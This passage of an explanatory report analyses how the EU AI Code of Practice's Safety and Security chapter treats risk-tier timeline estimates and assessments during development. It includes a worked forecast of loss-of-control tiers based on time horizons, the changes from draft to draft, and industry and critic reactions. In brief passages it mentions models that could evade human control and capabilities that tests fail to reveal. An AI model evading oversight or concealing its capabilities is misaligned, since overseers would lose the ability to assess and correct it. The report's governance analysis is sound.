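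Under Measure 3.5, companies must use "best efforts" to collect information for their timeline estimates when they monitor released models. This information could change an estimate considerably. For example, if users with better tools get a model to complete much longer tasks than the company managed in its own tests, the company is closer to the next tier than it thought. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office gave the Signatory Taskforce, its forum for discussing the Code with signatories, a presentation on how analysing real-world use can complement tests before release.

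In the Model Report, the company also describes the techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, including other AI models. It describes how future models may differ in capabilities and propensities, and which new mitigations it plans. It does not have to give probabilities or mention tiers, but the AI Office can compare the report with the company's Framework. If a company estimates in its Framework that the next tier is three years away but describes plans for a far more capable model in its Model Report, the Office has good reason to ask for an explanation.

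Companies must also use the Model Report to explain material changes in the risk landscape. Examples in Measure 7.5 include new architectures that greatly improve efficiency, and scaling laws (regular relationships between performance and inputs such as training compute) that suggest new ways to improve models. Such discoveries could quickly make estimates based on past trends obsolete.

In a recital, Samwald and colleagues write that information about future developments and business activities "will be understood as subject to change", so signatories are not promising to meet their timeline estimates. This is reasonable, because companies that feared being held to a date would be tempted to give ranges too wide to be useful.

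### An invented estimate

Suppose a company measures one part of its loss-of-control risk by the length of the machine learning projects that a model can complete half of the time. The length of a project is the time it would take a skilled human. METR calls this measure a model's time horizon. The company's first tier starts at ten hours and its next at 160 hours, or four working weeks. Its best model, which it has not released, has a time horizon of 20 hours. It has therefore reached the first tier and needs three doublings to reach the next:

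log₂(160 ÷ 20) = log₂(8) = 3

The time to the next tier is three times the doubling time:

| Case | Doubling time | Time to the 160-hour tier |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 3 months | 9 months |
| Central | 4 months | 12 months |
| Slow | 7 months | 21 months |

These doubling times are realistic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reported that time horizons on largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the company would reach the tier in just under 11 months. The slow case is close to the older trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put growth at about threefold per year before 2024 and tenfold per year in early 2026, which correspond to doubling times of about 7.6 and 3.6 months.

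Using METR's template, the company might write:

> As of 1 December 2026, we estimate a 10% probability that we will have a model that reaches our 160-hour tier for loss of control within 9 months (by September 2027), a 50% probability within 12 months (by December 2027) and a 90% probability within 21 months (by September 2028). Our best model has a time horizon of 20 hours, which is three doublings below the tier. We expect a doubling time of four months, slightly slower than the recent public trend, because we think some of the recent gains will be hard to repeat. Our fast and slow cases use three and seven months. We assume that our models will keep pace with the public trend, that our training compute will grow as planned, and that progress on software tasks is a good guide to progress on machine learning projects. The forecast is uncertain because we have few test projects longer than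 40 hours and our tests may underestimate our current model. Progress may also be slower on projects whose results are hard to check. If our models speed up our own research, the doubling time could fall below three months.

This would probably satisfy Measure 1.1, because it contains a distribution, a justification, assumptions and uncertainties. The AI Office could still question several of its points.

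The 160-hour tier is far outside the range that researchers have measured well. The tasks behind METR's original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, and a 160-hour project is 20 times as long. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had harder tasks, on which public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. The company would still have to extend the trend well past the data, and it would need new test projects to know when it had reached the tier.

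The trend also may not apply to this kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures, but cautioned that it may be weaker for tasks whose results are hard to verify. Many machine learning projects are of this kind. The LessWrong post also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's November figure shows no sign of a slowdown so far, so the company should explain why it expects one.

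An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the doubling time. If the current model could manage 40 hours with better tools, the company would be one doubling closer, and the central estimate would fall from 12 months to eight. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven would add nine months to the 12-month estimate.

The company should also account for its development schedule, because its progress comes in steps, with each new model. Suppose it will finish new models 10 and 16 months from now. At a four-month doubling time, the first would have a time horizon of about 113 hours and the second about 320 hours. The company would pass the tier at month 16 instead of month 12, with a model at twice the required level.

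Finally, the estimate may show that the company is already late. If the tier requires stronger security before development begins, and the company needs nine months to build that security and four more to develop the model, it needs 13 months but has only 12 in the central case.

### Why vague tiers make an estimate impossible to check

In December 2027, anyone with access to the company's best model and a good set of test projects could check whether it had reached the 160-hour tier. Suppose the company had instead defined the tier as a model that "substantially accelerates AI research". A year later, its model writes most of the code for experiments, but staff still choose which experiments to run. The company could say that it had passed the tier, as predicted, or that it had not, which would also be consistent with its forecast distribution. Nobody could show that either answer was wrong,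 even if the company had predicted six months or three years instead.

Actual tiers can have this problem even when they are more detailed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies' safety frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) identifies a related problem in cybersecurity, where companies often leave it unclear whether a threshold concerns only the model's raw capability or also the user's skill. If a model could help experts attack well-defended targets six months from now but could not help novices do so for two years, a forecast of one year would be too late for experts and too early for novices.

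The paper also criticises thresholds that compare a new model with AI that is already available. Such a tier becomes harder to reach as other models improve. A company could develop a far more dangerous model and remain below its tier because its competitors had done the same. Its forecast would depend partly on their progress, and a missed date would reveal little about the company's own progress.

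The rule that tiers must be measurable should prevent the worst cases, but the chapter does not specify how precise the measurement has to be. The rule is also much harder to follow for some risks than for others. METR acknowledges that the descriptions in its template do not always explain how to measure a tier, and for harmful manipulation it leaves the tier blank for the company to fill in. Signatories cannot leave it blank, because harmful manipulation is one of the four specified risks. They need both a measurable tier and an estimate of when their models will pass it.

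Precise tiers also have a disadvantage. METR warns that benchmark scores do not map clearly to a model's capacity for real-world harm. A company could predict a test score almost perfectly and still be wrong about when its models become dangerous. This is a reason to choose tests carefully, but not to prefer a vague tier, because a company with a vague tier cannot find out that its forecast was wrong.

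### When an estimate turns out to be wrong

The Code of Practice sets no standard of accuracy for timeline estimates. Companies do not have to compare their past estimates with what happened, and reaching a tier earlier than predicted has no automatic consequences. If the invented company reached 160 hours in June 2027, it would still need to show that the risk was acceptable before it proceeded, but that duty comes from reaching the tier and would apply even if the forecast had been exactly right. Reaching a tier early is a problem mainly for a company that has not finished its preparations.

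A poor forecasting record might count against a company indirectly, through the safety margin used to decide whether risks are acceptable. That margin has to allow for the historical accuracy of similar assessments. One could argue that timeline estimates count as such assessments, since they appear in the Framework's part on acceptable risk. However, the glossary's definition of risk assessment covers identifying, analysing and judging risks and does not mention forecasting, so a company could reasonably conclude that its missed dates have no bearing on the margin.

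Companies must at least keep the estimates current, since they have to keep the contents of the Framework up to date. The yearly review would often be too late for this. At a doubling time of three months, a model family could go from 20 hours to 320 between two reviews. The AI Office receives each version of the Framework, so it could compile a company's forecasting record itself.

That would be harder if the tiers had changed in the meantime. Between August and November 2025, METR raised one of its template's tiers for automated AI research from eight-hour to 40-hour projects. This is harmless in a template, but if a company did the same, a model that had passed the tier could fall back below it, and at a four-month doubling time the date for reaching it would be about nine months later. The company would have to justify the new tier, but the chapter doesn't rule out the change.

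*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code for giving companies too little practical guidance on turning requirements such as measurable tiers into a working system. The paper overstates how strict the requirements are by listing quantitative risk indicators among them, when the final text also permits qualitative risk estimates. But the criticism about guidance is fair for timeline estimates. The AI Office could address this gap without a new version of the Code because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it may issue guidance to clarify the Code's concepts. For example, it could recommend that companies give percentiles and keep reporting against the old definition for a while after they change a tier.

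## How did the provisions change from the first draft to the final text?

Between November 2024 and July 2025, the chairs narrowed the forecasting requirement from every risk tier a company had not yet reached to only the next one. They also stopped suggesting how often a company should assess a model during training. But the final text restored a six-monthly reassessment that the third draft had removed, and it has a firmer rule on when development may continue.

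The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024. Stakeholders had two weeks to comment, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs called the text "light in detail" and added open questions, such as what the tiers should be.

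The second draft followed five weeks later, on 19 December. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs warned that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not got to them yet. They received 336 responses and published the third draft on 11 March 2025. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), they wanted commitments that were clear but left room for changes in technology. The final text came four months later.

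In the second and third drafts, the chairs briefly explain what they changed and why, but in the final text they do not. In their statement on the final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, they mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but do not link them to particular changes. So their reasons for the last round of changes, including the biggest cut to forecasting, are mostly unknown.

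| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework ready | Before training | Before the final training run | When planning the model, at most four weeks after notification | At most four weeks after notification and at least two weeks before release |
| Checks during training | At regular milestones, e.g. every fourfold rise in effective compute | At preset milestones, e.g. every two- to fourfold rise | At milestones based on compute, process or test results | Quick checks at trigger points, with no suggested spacing |
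| Reassessment after release | Every six months | Every six months | After a material change | After a material change, and every six months for the most capable models |
| Tiers to forecast | None; forecasts concern "risk indicators" | Every unreached tier | Every tier that depends on capabilities the company's released models lack | The next tier |
| Standard for forecasts | Best effort | Best effort, with uncertainty and intermediate milestones | Best efforts and state-of-the-art methods, with reasons | Reasons, assumptions and uncertainties |
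| Numerical targets | None for these provisions | Yes | None | None |

### Preparing before training

Under the first draft, before starting a training run, a company would update its Framework as necessary and make sure its internal and external evaluators were ready. Measure 6.1 of the second draft was more specific. Before the final training run, the company had to have a Framework it was ready to implement, design and test its evaluations, and give the evaluators advance notice.

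In the third draft, the chairs linked the Framework deadline to the company's notification that it had, or would have, a model with systemic risk. The company would need a Framework in place when planning the model, and at the latest four weeks after notifying. The chairs described this as a clarification, but it also allowed a later date. In the earlier example of a 100-day training run, a newcomer could confirm its Framework as late as day 42, while the second draft would have required one before day 1.

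The final text keeps the four-week deadline but drops the reference to planning. This weakens the requirement mainly for newcomers. It also makes the deadline easier to enforce, because the AI Office knows when a company notified the Commission but can't easily tell when the company began planning a model.

The requirement to have evaluators ready disappeared less obviously. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs explained that Measure II.4.11 now covered "evaluator readiness". The measure covers evaluators' qualifications, access, resources and time, but neither it nor the corresponding appendix in the final text requires evaluators to be ready before training. This change weakens the requirement while adding little flexibility, since the second draft already let companies choose their evaluators and design their own tests. A company that starts preparing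 more demanding tests only after a quick check raises concerns may have to wait weeks for an answer while the model keeps improving.

### How often to check a model during training

The compute milestones in the drafts used "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in methods. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computation doubles the effective compute of a given amount of hardware. The first draft gave every fourfold increase as an example milestone. The second gave every two- to fourfold increase, and suggested wider spacing early in training and closer spacing later.

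The earlier example run of 1.6 × 10^27 operations is 160 times the Act's threshold. Suppose the company's methods stay the same throughout. The number of doublings and quadruplings after the threshold is:

log₂(160) ≈ 7.3 and log₄(160) ≈ 3.7

The company would pass seven milestones after the threshold if they were spaced twofold apart, and three if they were spaced fourfold apart. Under the final text, it could try to justify doing only one check.

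The figures in the drafts were only examples, so the chairs weakened the provision only modestly by removing them and did not remove a binding rule. The examples would have helped the AI Office to question a company that tested much less often. The final text requires "appropriate" trigger points without suggesting any spacing, so the Office has to decide what is appropriate without a reference value.

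The chairs had better reasons for allowing other kinds of milestones. The third draft added milestones based on steps in the development process, such as the end of a fine-tuning phase or the moment when a model gets internet access, and on test scores or training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training data. The chairs wanted to take "ongoing technical developments" into account. The change made the provision more flexible and probably more effective, since a model can become more dangerous with little extra training compute.

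The final list of examples adds time and inference compute but leaves out test scores and training loss. Companies can still use the omitted measures because the list is not exhaustive.

The third draft also required companies to define and document their milestones before training. Under the final text, a newcomer could see its first results before committing to a testing schedule. This makes the rule weaker for newcomers, although a company may have good reasons to change its schedule when training does not go as planned.

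### How thorough the checks had to be

None of the drafts specified how thorough an assessment during training had to be. In the first, companies would "collect evidence" at each milestone. In the second and third, they would assess risks and mitigate them if necessary. The second draft allowed different methods at different stages, and in the third, the chairs suggested that companies could start with methods that needed fewer resources and then use more thorough ones.

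However, the third draft also required state-of-the-art elicitation for all model evaluations, in proportion to the risk, and a strict regulator could have applied that requirement at every milestone. The final text allows lighter-touch evaluations, which prevents this reading. Each check may find less, but companies can run more of them. Whether the change weakens oversight overall depends on how many checks companies run, which the final text lets them decide.

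### Looking ahead to the next check

Under the second draft, a company would collect additional evidence if the results of a check during training suggested that the model might reach a high tier before the next milestone.

The third draft went further by requiring companies to assess, at every milestone, whether they could reasonably foresee the model reaching, before the next milestone, a tier for which they lacked adequate mitigations. If so, they had to have those mitigations in place before the model reached that tier.

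The final text keeps the idea in a more general form, which gives companies more flexibility but makes the requirement somewhat weaker. If a company can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable, it must act before proceeding. In the earlier example, where a model solved 41 hacking tasks at one check and seemed likely to pass the tier before the next, both versions would require the company to prepare. But the third draft would have required the company to consider this possibility at each milestone, whereas the final text does not specify when to do so. A company that does not look ahead could claim that it foresaw nothing, although the AI Office could reply that it reasonably should have.

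The chairs also removed the third draft's only explicit reference to pausing during training. Under that provision, companies would have had procedures, such as automated benchmarks, to detect changes in risk that "warrant pausing development" for further assessment. The final text leaves open whether training may continue during an assessment.

The final text is firmer about the decision that follows an assessment. In the third draft, companies committed to using the results to "inform the decision" about whether to proceed. If the risk was unacceptable, they had to reduce it and repeat the analysis before proceeding. Under the final text, they "will only proceed" if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. The practical difference may be small when a company has found an unacceptable risk, but it is larger when the company has not reached a conclusion, because the final wording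 requires it to find the risks acceptable before continuing.

### Assessment before internal use

Measure 6.3 of the second draft required an assessment before a company deployed a model "internally or externally", with the evidence fully documented in a Model Report. This would have covered the months when a company's own staff use a model before customers do.

In the third draft, the chairs emphasized assessment before a model goes on the market, and giving more people access became one example of a development milestone. The final text requires a full assessment at least before release and lists user access as a possible basis for a quick check. Assessment before internal use thus went from required to optional, which is one of the clearest ways the provisions weakened across the four texts. The chairs said they shortened the text mainly to remove overlap with other Commitments, and their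 explanation of the shortened Commitment did not mention internal deployment.

The second draft reduced the documentation requirements. Under the first draft, a company would prepare a safety report for every model with systemic risk that it developed, and update the report during training as the risks warranted. From the second draft onwards, a company would prepare a Model Report only for models it placed on the EU market.

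The chairs also dropped a requirement for the report to match what the company used for its internal decisions. Respondents had called this onerous, and the chairs gave the example that legal departments might demand strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. The concern is sensible, because a rule that discourages staff from writing down bad news could make the assessments worse. But the AI Office can learn less from a report written for it than from the one the company's managers relied on.

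### Reassessment after release

Under the first draft, a company would revisit its risk assessment at least every six months after deployment, especially by re-running relevant evaluations. The second draft kept this interval and set targets of re-running all the evaluations relevant to the highest risk tier and half of those relevant to lower tiers.

In the third draft, the chairs replaced the fixed cycle with "more flexible trigger criteria" to avoid creating unnecessary work. A company would update its Model Report when it had reason to believe that a material change had undermined its case that the risk was acceptable.

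Relying on triggers alone works only if a company notices them. If its original tests underestimated a model and nobody tests the model again, the company may have no reason to suspect a problem. Re-running tests on a schedule can reveal such errors.

The final text combines both approaches, with triggers for all models and six-monthly updates for the most capable ones. It is clearly stronger than the third draft. Its regular cycle covers fewer models than the second draft's but requires more for each, because every update must be based on a full assessment.

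The exceptions reduce the gain. A company can skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, even though advances in the science of evaluation can reveal new risks in an unchanged model. Those advances were one reason the second draft gave for periodic reassessment.

The final wording also leaves it unclear whether a capability has "changed" when a company discovers it. The third draft listed "further elicitation" as a way capabilities might change, so finding a hidden ability would have counted. The corresponding examples in the final text are further training, additional tools and more inference compute, so a company might argue that better prompts only revealed what the model could always do. It would still have to update the report if the discovery materially undermined its conclusion about the risk, so the ambiguity mainly affects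 whether it has to keep looking for hidden capabilities.

Another exception covers models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The chairs introduced an earlier version in the third draft, warning that too broad a definition could open "a big loop-hole" and asking for critical feedback. That draft required the new model to derive directly from the reference model, for example through fine-tuning, and the reference model to have gone through the Code's risk management process. In the final text, the new model no longer has to derive from the reference model, and a model released before the Code can serve as a reference without going through that process. These changes save companies work on low-risk models but weaken the chairs' safeguards against the loophole.

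The provisions became less ambitious about models that companies no longer offer. Under the second draft, providers of open-source models would have continued to monitor them after retirement. The chairs removed this requirement because it seemed hard to implement, especially for models that anyone can download, and not the best use of resources. This weakened the provisions, but probably only slightly, since a company has little control over copies on other people's computers.

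### Why the numerical targets disappeared

The targets for re-running evaluations were among many "key performance indicators" in the second draft. Another was that companies should estimate timelines for 100% of the tiers they had not yet reached. The chairs called the indicators preliminary and asked for feedback. They removed all the indicators in the third draft and told readers not to expect any in the final text.

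Their main reason was that the targets were vulnerable to "specification gaming", or meeting the letter of a requirement while missing its purpose. They gave this reason for targets on evidence, evaluations, exploratory research and monitoring. For example, the second draft set a target of an average of two forms of evidence that did not depend on testing the model. A company could meet it with a quick literature review and a short comparison with competitors' products.

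The chairs also criticised a target that compared the engineering hours spent on drawing out a model's abilities with those spent on the company's largest internal project outside safety. They concluded that the target did not suit the size and structure of many companies and would not be sufficient. A company could meet it by assigning many people to work that achieved little.

The chairs did not give a separate reason for removing the forecasting target, but the target had the same weakness. A company could reach 100% by predicting that it would pass every tier "within ten years". It could also define fewer tiers. Removing the target changed little by itself, because the measure already required an estimate for every unreached tier.

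The targets for re-running evaluations were more useful. An outsider could have checked whether a company had repeated all of its 20 most important tests or only 18. Judging the quality of the tests would have been harder, but an outsider could at least have seen if a company had stopped testing. Dropping these targets gave the chairs more flexibility but made companies' testing harder to compare.

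The chairs could have seen the difficulty earlier, because one of the principles in their first draft was to make the requirements hard to circumvent, for example by avoiding unnecessary proxy metrics. Many of the targets they added five weeks later were such proxies.

### Which tiers companies had to forecast

Under Sub-Measure 9.4 of the first draft, companies would have made "best effort estimates of timelines" for developing a model that triggers their systemic risk indicators. Because they would have had indicators for each potentially dangerous capability, propensity and other source of risk, this could have required a very large number of estimates. The draft also didn't explain when a model "triggers" an indicator.

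The second draft replaced the indicators with risk tiers. Companies would define tiers for every risk they identified and estimate when they would reach each tier they had not yet reached. A company with three unreached tiers for each of four risks would have had to make 12 estimates under the second draft, compared with four under the final text.

In the third draft, the chairs limited forecasting to tiers that depend on specific model capabilities, in response to feedback that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict than capabilities. This is a good reason, since outcomes also depend on attackers and their targets.

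The change also created a possible way around the requirement. Companies could still define their tiers by harmful outcomes or scenarios, and they might have argued that such a tier did not depend on any specific capability and so needed no forecast. The final text is stricter than the third draft on this point because it requires companies to define every tier at least partly by capabilities, which makes that argument much harder.

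The chairs then limited the forecast to the next tier. Their argument about outcomes doesn't explain this, since the distant tiers are also based on capabilities. The main argument for the change is that distant forecasts are less precise. In the earlier example of a loss-of-control tier, a model could complete 20-hour projects and the next tier started at 160 hours. Suppose there was another tier at 640 hours, which is five doublings away:

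| Tier | Doublings needed | Fast case (3 months each) | Central case (4 months) | Slow case (7 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 3 | 9 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| 640 hours | 5 | 15 months | 20 months | 35 months |

The gap between the fast and slow cases grows from 12 months to 20, but a company that needs 18 months to prepare for the 640-hour tier would still benefit from knowing that the tier might arrive in 15. The AI Office would have received both estimates under the second and third drafts, but under the final text it receives only the first unless the company volunteers the second.

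This loss is more serious because the final text also changed which tiers companies must define. All three drafts required a tier at which the risk would be intolerable or unacceptable, at least without appropriate safeguards, so a forecast for every relevant tier would normally have included the most important one. The final text requires only a tier that the model has not reached. A company with several tiers below the level it considers unacceptable can therefore comply for years without saying when it expects to reach that level. Requiring a forecast for only one tier saves companies some work, but it weakens the forecasting provisions more than any other change.

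The starting point for forecasts also changed. In the third draft, a company would forecast capabilities that its models "already available on the market" lacked. If an unreleased model had already passed a tier, the company would still have had to include that tier in its estimates, and would presumably have reported that it had developed the model. The final text counts all existing models, including unreleased ones, so the company moves on to the next tier. This makes the forecast more relevant to the company's most advanced models. But the AI Office may no longer be able to infer from the estimate that the company has an unreleased model in a higher tier, unless the company states which tier it has reached.

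The set of risks also changed. The second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to consider. The final text leaves it out of the four specified risks, so companies do not always have to make a forecast for it. The chairs made tiers optional for additional risks in the third draft because respondents had pointed out that tiers might not be appropriate. The final text partly restores the second draft's requirement by requiring companies to have a reason for not using tiers.

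### How good the estimates had to be

The first two drafts called for a "best-effort" estimate. The third required "best efforts and state-of-the-art methods", with quantitative estimates where possible. It also required companies to state their assumptions, justifications, and the reasons for any uncertainty.

The final text retains the assumptions, justifications and uncertainties but drops the explicit standard for methods. The AI Office could argue that the standard still applies indirectly, because the Framework as a whole must be state-of-the-art. A company could answer that this requirement concerns its risk management in general and that a simple, well-reasoned estimate is enough. The wording supports either reading. The change from quantitative estimates "where possible" to estimates that "may" consist of ranges or distributions more clearly weakens the text.

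The second draft contained another useful requirement that is not in the final text. Companies would have described intermediate milestones, such as changes in quantitative indicators, that they expected to see before a model reached a tier. In the example above, a company expecting to go from 20-hour to 160-hour projects in 12 months could have predicted 40 hours after four months and 80 after eight. If its best model managed 80 hours after only four months, everyone with access to the forecast would know it needed revising.

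The chairs brought back part of this idea in the third draft's rules on risk analysis. Companies would use quantitative indicators to look for early warning signs and track their progress towards each tier, and would consider defining at least one indicator per tier. The final text has no equivalent requirement. Companies can still include such milestones among their assumptions, but few will want to give a regulator more chances to see that they were wrong. Dropping the requirement mainly weakened the provisions, since a company that had already made a serious forecast could have met it with little extra work.

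Measure II.1.5 of the third draft would also have required companies to refine and validate their estimates over time, for example by comparing them with historical trends or similar estimates. "Validate" could have meant checking old forecasts against what happened, although this was not explicit in the draft. The final text has no such requirement, so a company can update an estimate without examining why the previous one was wrong.

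The third draft also described the estimates as a way to help companies prepare appropriate mitigations. The final text omits this description. It imposed no separate duty, but it would have helped the AI Office argue that an estimate too vague to plan around was inadequate. Without it, the Office has to rely on the chapter's general purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

### Tests designed for forecasting

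A company can make better forecasts if it designs its tests for forecasting. In a scaling law experiment, for example, developers train a series of models with increasing amounts of compute, measure how performance changes, and extrapolate the trend to a larger model. This works best when the test is hard enough that the strongest models make some mistakes, but easy enough that the weaker ones get something right.

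The first draft mentioned such work as an option. The second encouraged companies to make their most important evaluations "forecast-ready" over time, with a target of 10% of the evaluations in a Model Report. To meet the target, a company with 20 evaluations would have needed two that allowed "some level of forecasting", which is a low bar.

In the third draft, the chairs strengthened this from encouragement to a best-efforts duty for evaluations central to the highest risk tiers. They also gave companies more choice of methods, including comparisons across model generations, because forecasting practice was still developing.

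The final text has no corresponding provision. Its appendix on evaluations covers scientific rigour, elicitation, mitigations, evaluators and their resources, but not forecasting techniques (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial website that reproduces the appendix). Companies still have to justify their timeline estimates, and some will need experiments of this kind to do it well. But they no longer commit to designing their tests for forecasting, so a company may find that its old results are of little use for predicting its next model.

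The chairs kept more of the provisions on gathering information after release. In the third draft, companies would use best efforts to monitor lower risk tiers as necessary for forecasting. In the final text, they use best efforts to gather any information relevant to their timeline estimates, a commitment at least as broad as the earlier one.

The final text adds a description of development plans for the next six months to the Model Report. The third draft's list of contents for the report had no equivalent. This addition partly compensates for the weaker forecasting rules in the near term, but it does not replace the lost estimates for distant tiers, which may lie well beyond those six months.

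## What did companies and critics say about these provisions?

Very little of the loud dispute over the Code concerned timeline estimates. Meta, Google, xAI and a large industry association all criticised the Code or the AI Act in July 2025, but none singled out forecasting or testing during development when explaining its position. Other critics thought the Safety and Security chapter left companies too free to choose risk tiers and testing schedules. Supporters of the chapter, including several of the companies it covers, mostly praised it for turning existing safety practices into a common standard.

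In *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the journalist Andrews listed the estimates among the chapter's main requirements, but the lawmakers and industry representatives quoted in the article did not comment on them.

### Does the chapter go beyond the AI Act?

Meta's main objection was that the Code goes further than the law, an argument it had already made about the second draft. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that in a confidential paper in early 2025, Meta called that draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to AI innovation in the EU. The draft was stricter on forecasting than the final text Meta objected to in July, but the quoted passage does not identify the measures Meta had in mind.

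On 18 July 2025, Meta announced that it would not sign the final text. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He added that the Code would hold back the development of frontier models in Europe and the European companies that want to build on them. Kaplan named no measure from any of the three chapters, so it is unclear how much of Meta's refusal was about safety.

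The European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe) also complained that key measures exceeded the Act's agreed scope, in *AI Act* (2025), a statement it issued the day the Code was published. Its criticism was more specific, and most of its examples came from the copyright chapter, such as complaint-handling procedures and requirements for search engines.

Officially, the Code adds nothing to the law. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a law firm's client note, quotes the stated aim of helping providers meet their obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". This position is defensible for assessment during development, because Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development. It is harder to defend for timeline estimates, which Article 55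 does not mention. A company arguably cannot mitigate a risk in time without knowing roughly when to expect it, which is a good reason to make forecasts but does not show that the Act requires them.

Meta's complaint therefore applies fairly well to the timeline estimates, though Meta did not mention them. The complaint matters less than it would against a binding rule, because a company takes on this duty only if it signs the Code.

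CCIA Europe also argued that signatories are at a disadvantage compared with companies that don't sign. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, expects the opposite. In its position paper, *GPAI Code of Practice*, it says that signatories will probably face fewer audits and simpler requests for information, while other companies will need gap analyses, independent evaluations and extensive documentation. CCIA Europe has a point on forecasting, because companies that don't sign can avoid it. But those companies still have the Article 55 duties, so ALLAI is probably right about the overall burden.

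### Would it cause delays, expose secrets or cost too much?

Google signed the Code but had concerns. In late July, Euronews (2025) quoted a blog post by Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Walker wrote that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but he warned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

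Walker did not connect the last two concerns to particular measures, though both could apply to the safety chapter. A full assessment can delay a model's release, particularly if outside evaluators need several weeks, although the AI Office does not have to approve the model first. A company's forecasts and its development plans for the next six months are also commercially sensitive. The chapter includes a recital under which the Office must handle the information it receives according to the Act's confidentiality rules. Those rules protect companies against publication, but some may still worry about leaks.

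CCIA Europe acknowledged that the final safety measures were clearer than before, but called them "overly prescriptive and disproportionate". It gave the example of external evaluation, which the quick checks during development do not require.

ALLAI criticised the external evaluation requirement for being too easy to avoid. A company can skip external evaluation if it cannot find suitable evaluators, or if its model is similarly safe to an earlier one. ALLAI objected that models with similar architectures can pose different risks depending on who uses them, where and how.

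The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, gave the best reply on cost in its response to the third draft. It argued that testing, monitoring and transparency cost only a small fraction of what is spent on the computation to train any model above the Act's threshold. It also cited Epoch AI's estimate that the rules on systemic risk covered only about 25 models at the time.

That reply is convincing for a company like Google but will be less so for smaller developers as the technology gets cheaper. In their closing statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs warned that there could be hundreds of models above the threshold within a few years, although they had designed the chapter for 5 to 15 companies. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, give companies a quick way to contest their classification, or consider criteria other than compute.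 The threshold had not changed a year later.

xAI's decision is some evidence that frontier developers could live with the safety chapter. In The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), the company said that it "supports AI safety" and would sign this chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions a clear overreach. A company so hostile to the rest of the rules had little reason to sign a chapter it thought unworkable. But it did not comment on individual safety measures, so its signature says little about what it thought of forecasting.

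### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Critics who thought the chapter too weak objected mainly to its risk tiers. ALLAI regards all systemic risks as inherently unacceptable, so it objected to the idea of an "acceptable" one. It sees no reason except profit to release a model that has proved able to evade human control or help people develop weapons of mass destruction. If companies are still to judge which risks are acceptable, ALLAI wants them to show what public benefit justifies the risk.

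The strict version of this position, that every systemic risk is unacceptable, is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which regulates models "with systemic risk" but allows companies to sell them. ALLAI also makes a narrower and stronger objection, that commercial actors should not define the risk tiers and acceptance criteria themselves because they have an interest in the outcome.

Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, shares some of this concern in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). He compares the chapter with aviation, where the US regulator tolerates fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. A regulator could eventually set similar limits for AI, but he concedes that this is difficult while the field is so young.

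Until then, Papadatos sees tiers as a useful form of commitment, because companies must decide what they will tolerate before they have a finished model they want to release. Campos (2025), founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, similarly said in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* that before the Code, no company had systematically announced for all its risks that it would stop if a model reached, say, 70% on a certain test. Campos also thought the chapter's structure made it hard to game, because each detailed measure serves a broader commitment to keep risk acceptable. A company that followed the wording of a measure but defeated its purpose would still break that commitment.

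Advance commitments are worth less if companies can change them when they become inconvenient. Shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models to exclude threats from insiders. In its statement on signing the Code, Anthropic cites an update to this standard as an example of why safety policies need to be flexible. It says it had come to understand the threats better and "clarified which actors are in-scope". Campos thought this was probably part of the truth, but suspected that Anthropic had also found it harder than expected to protect against its own employees and was not ready in time.

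Both explanations could be true, and an outsider would struggle to tell them apart. The Code would help a little, because companies have to record and explain such changes. Campos reads it as also requiring protection against insiders, which would prevent a company from dropping that security goal. The Code sets no comparable minimum for risk tiers.

ALLAI welcomed the removal of the "unacceptable" tier that had appeared in earlier drafts, because it believed that companies would have had to intervene only when a model was about to reach that tier. This concern is reasonable, even though the change made the forecasts less useful and the AI Office lost the most important one.

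### Who should decide when to test?

ALLAI also came closest to criticising the trigger points when it complained that the chapter leaves "assessment milestones largely in the hands of" the companies. This is a fair description of the rules on trigger points.

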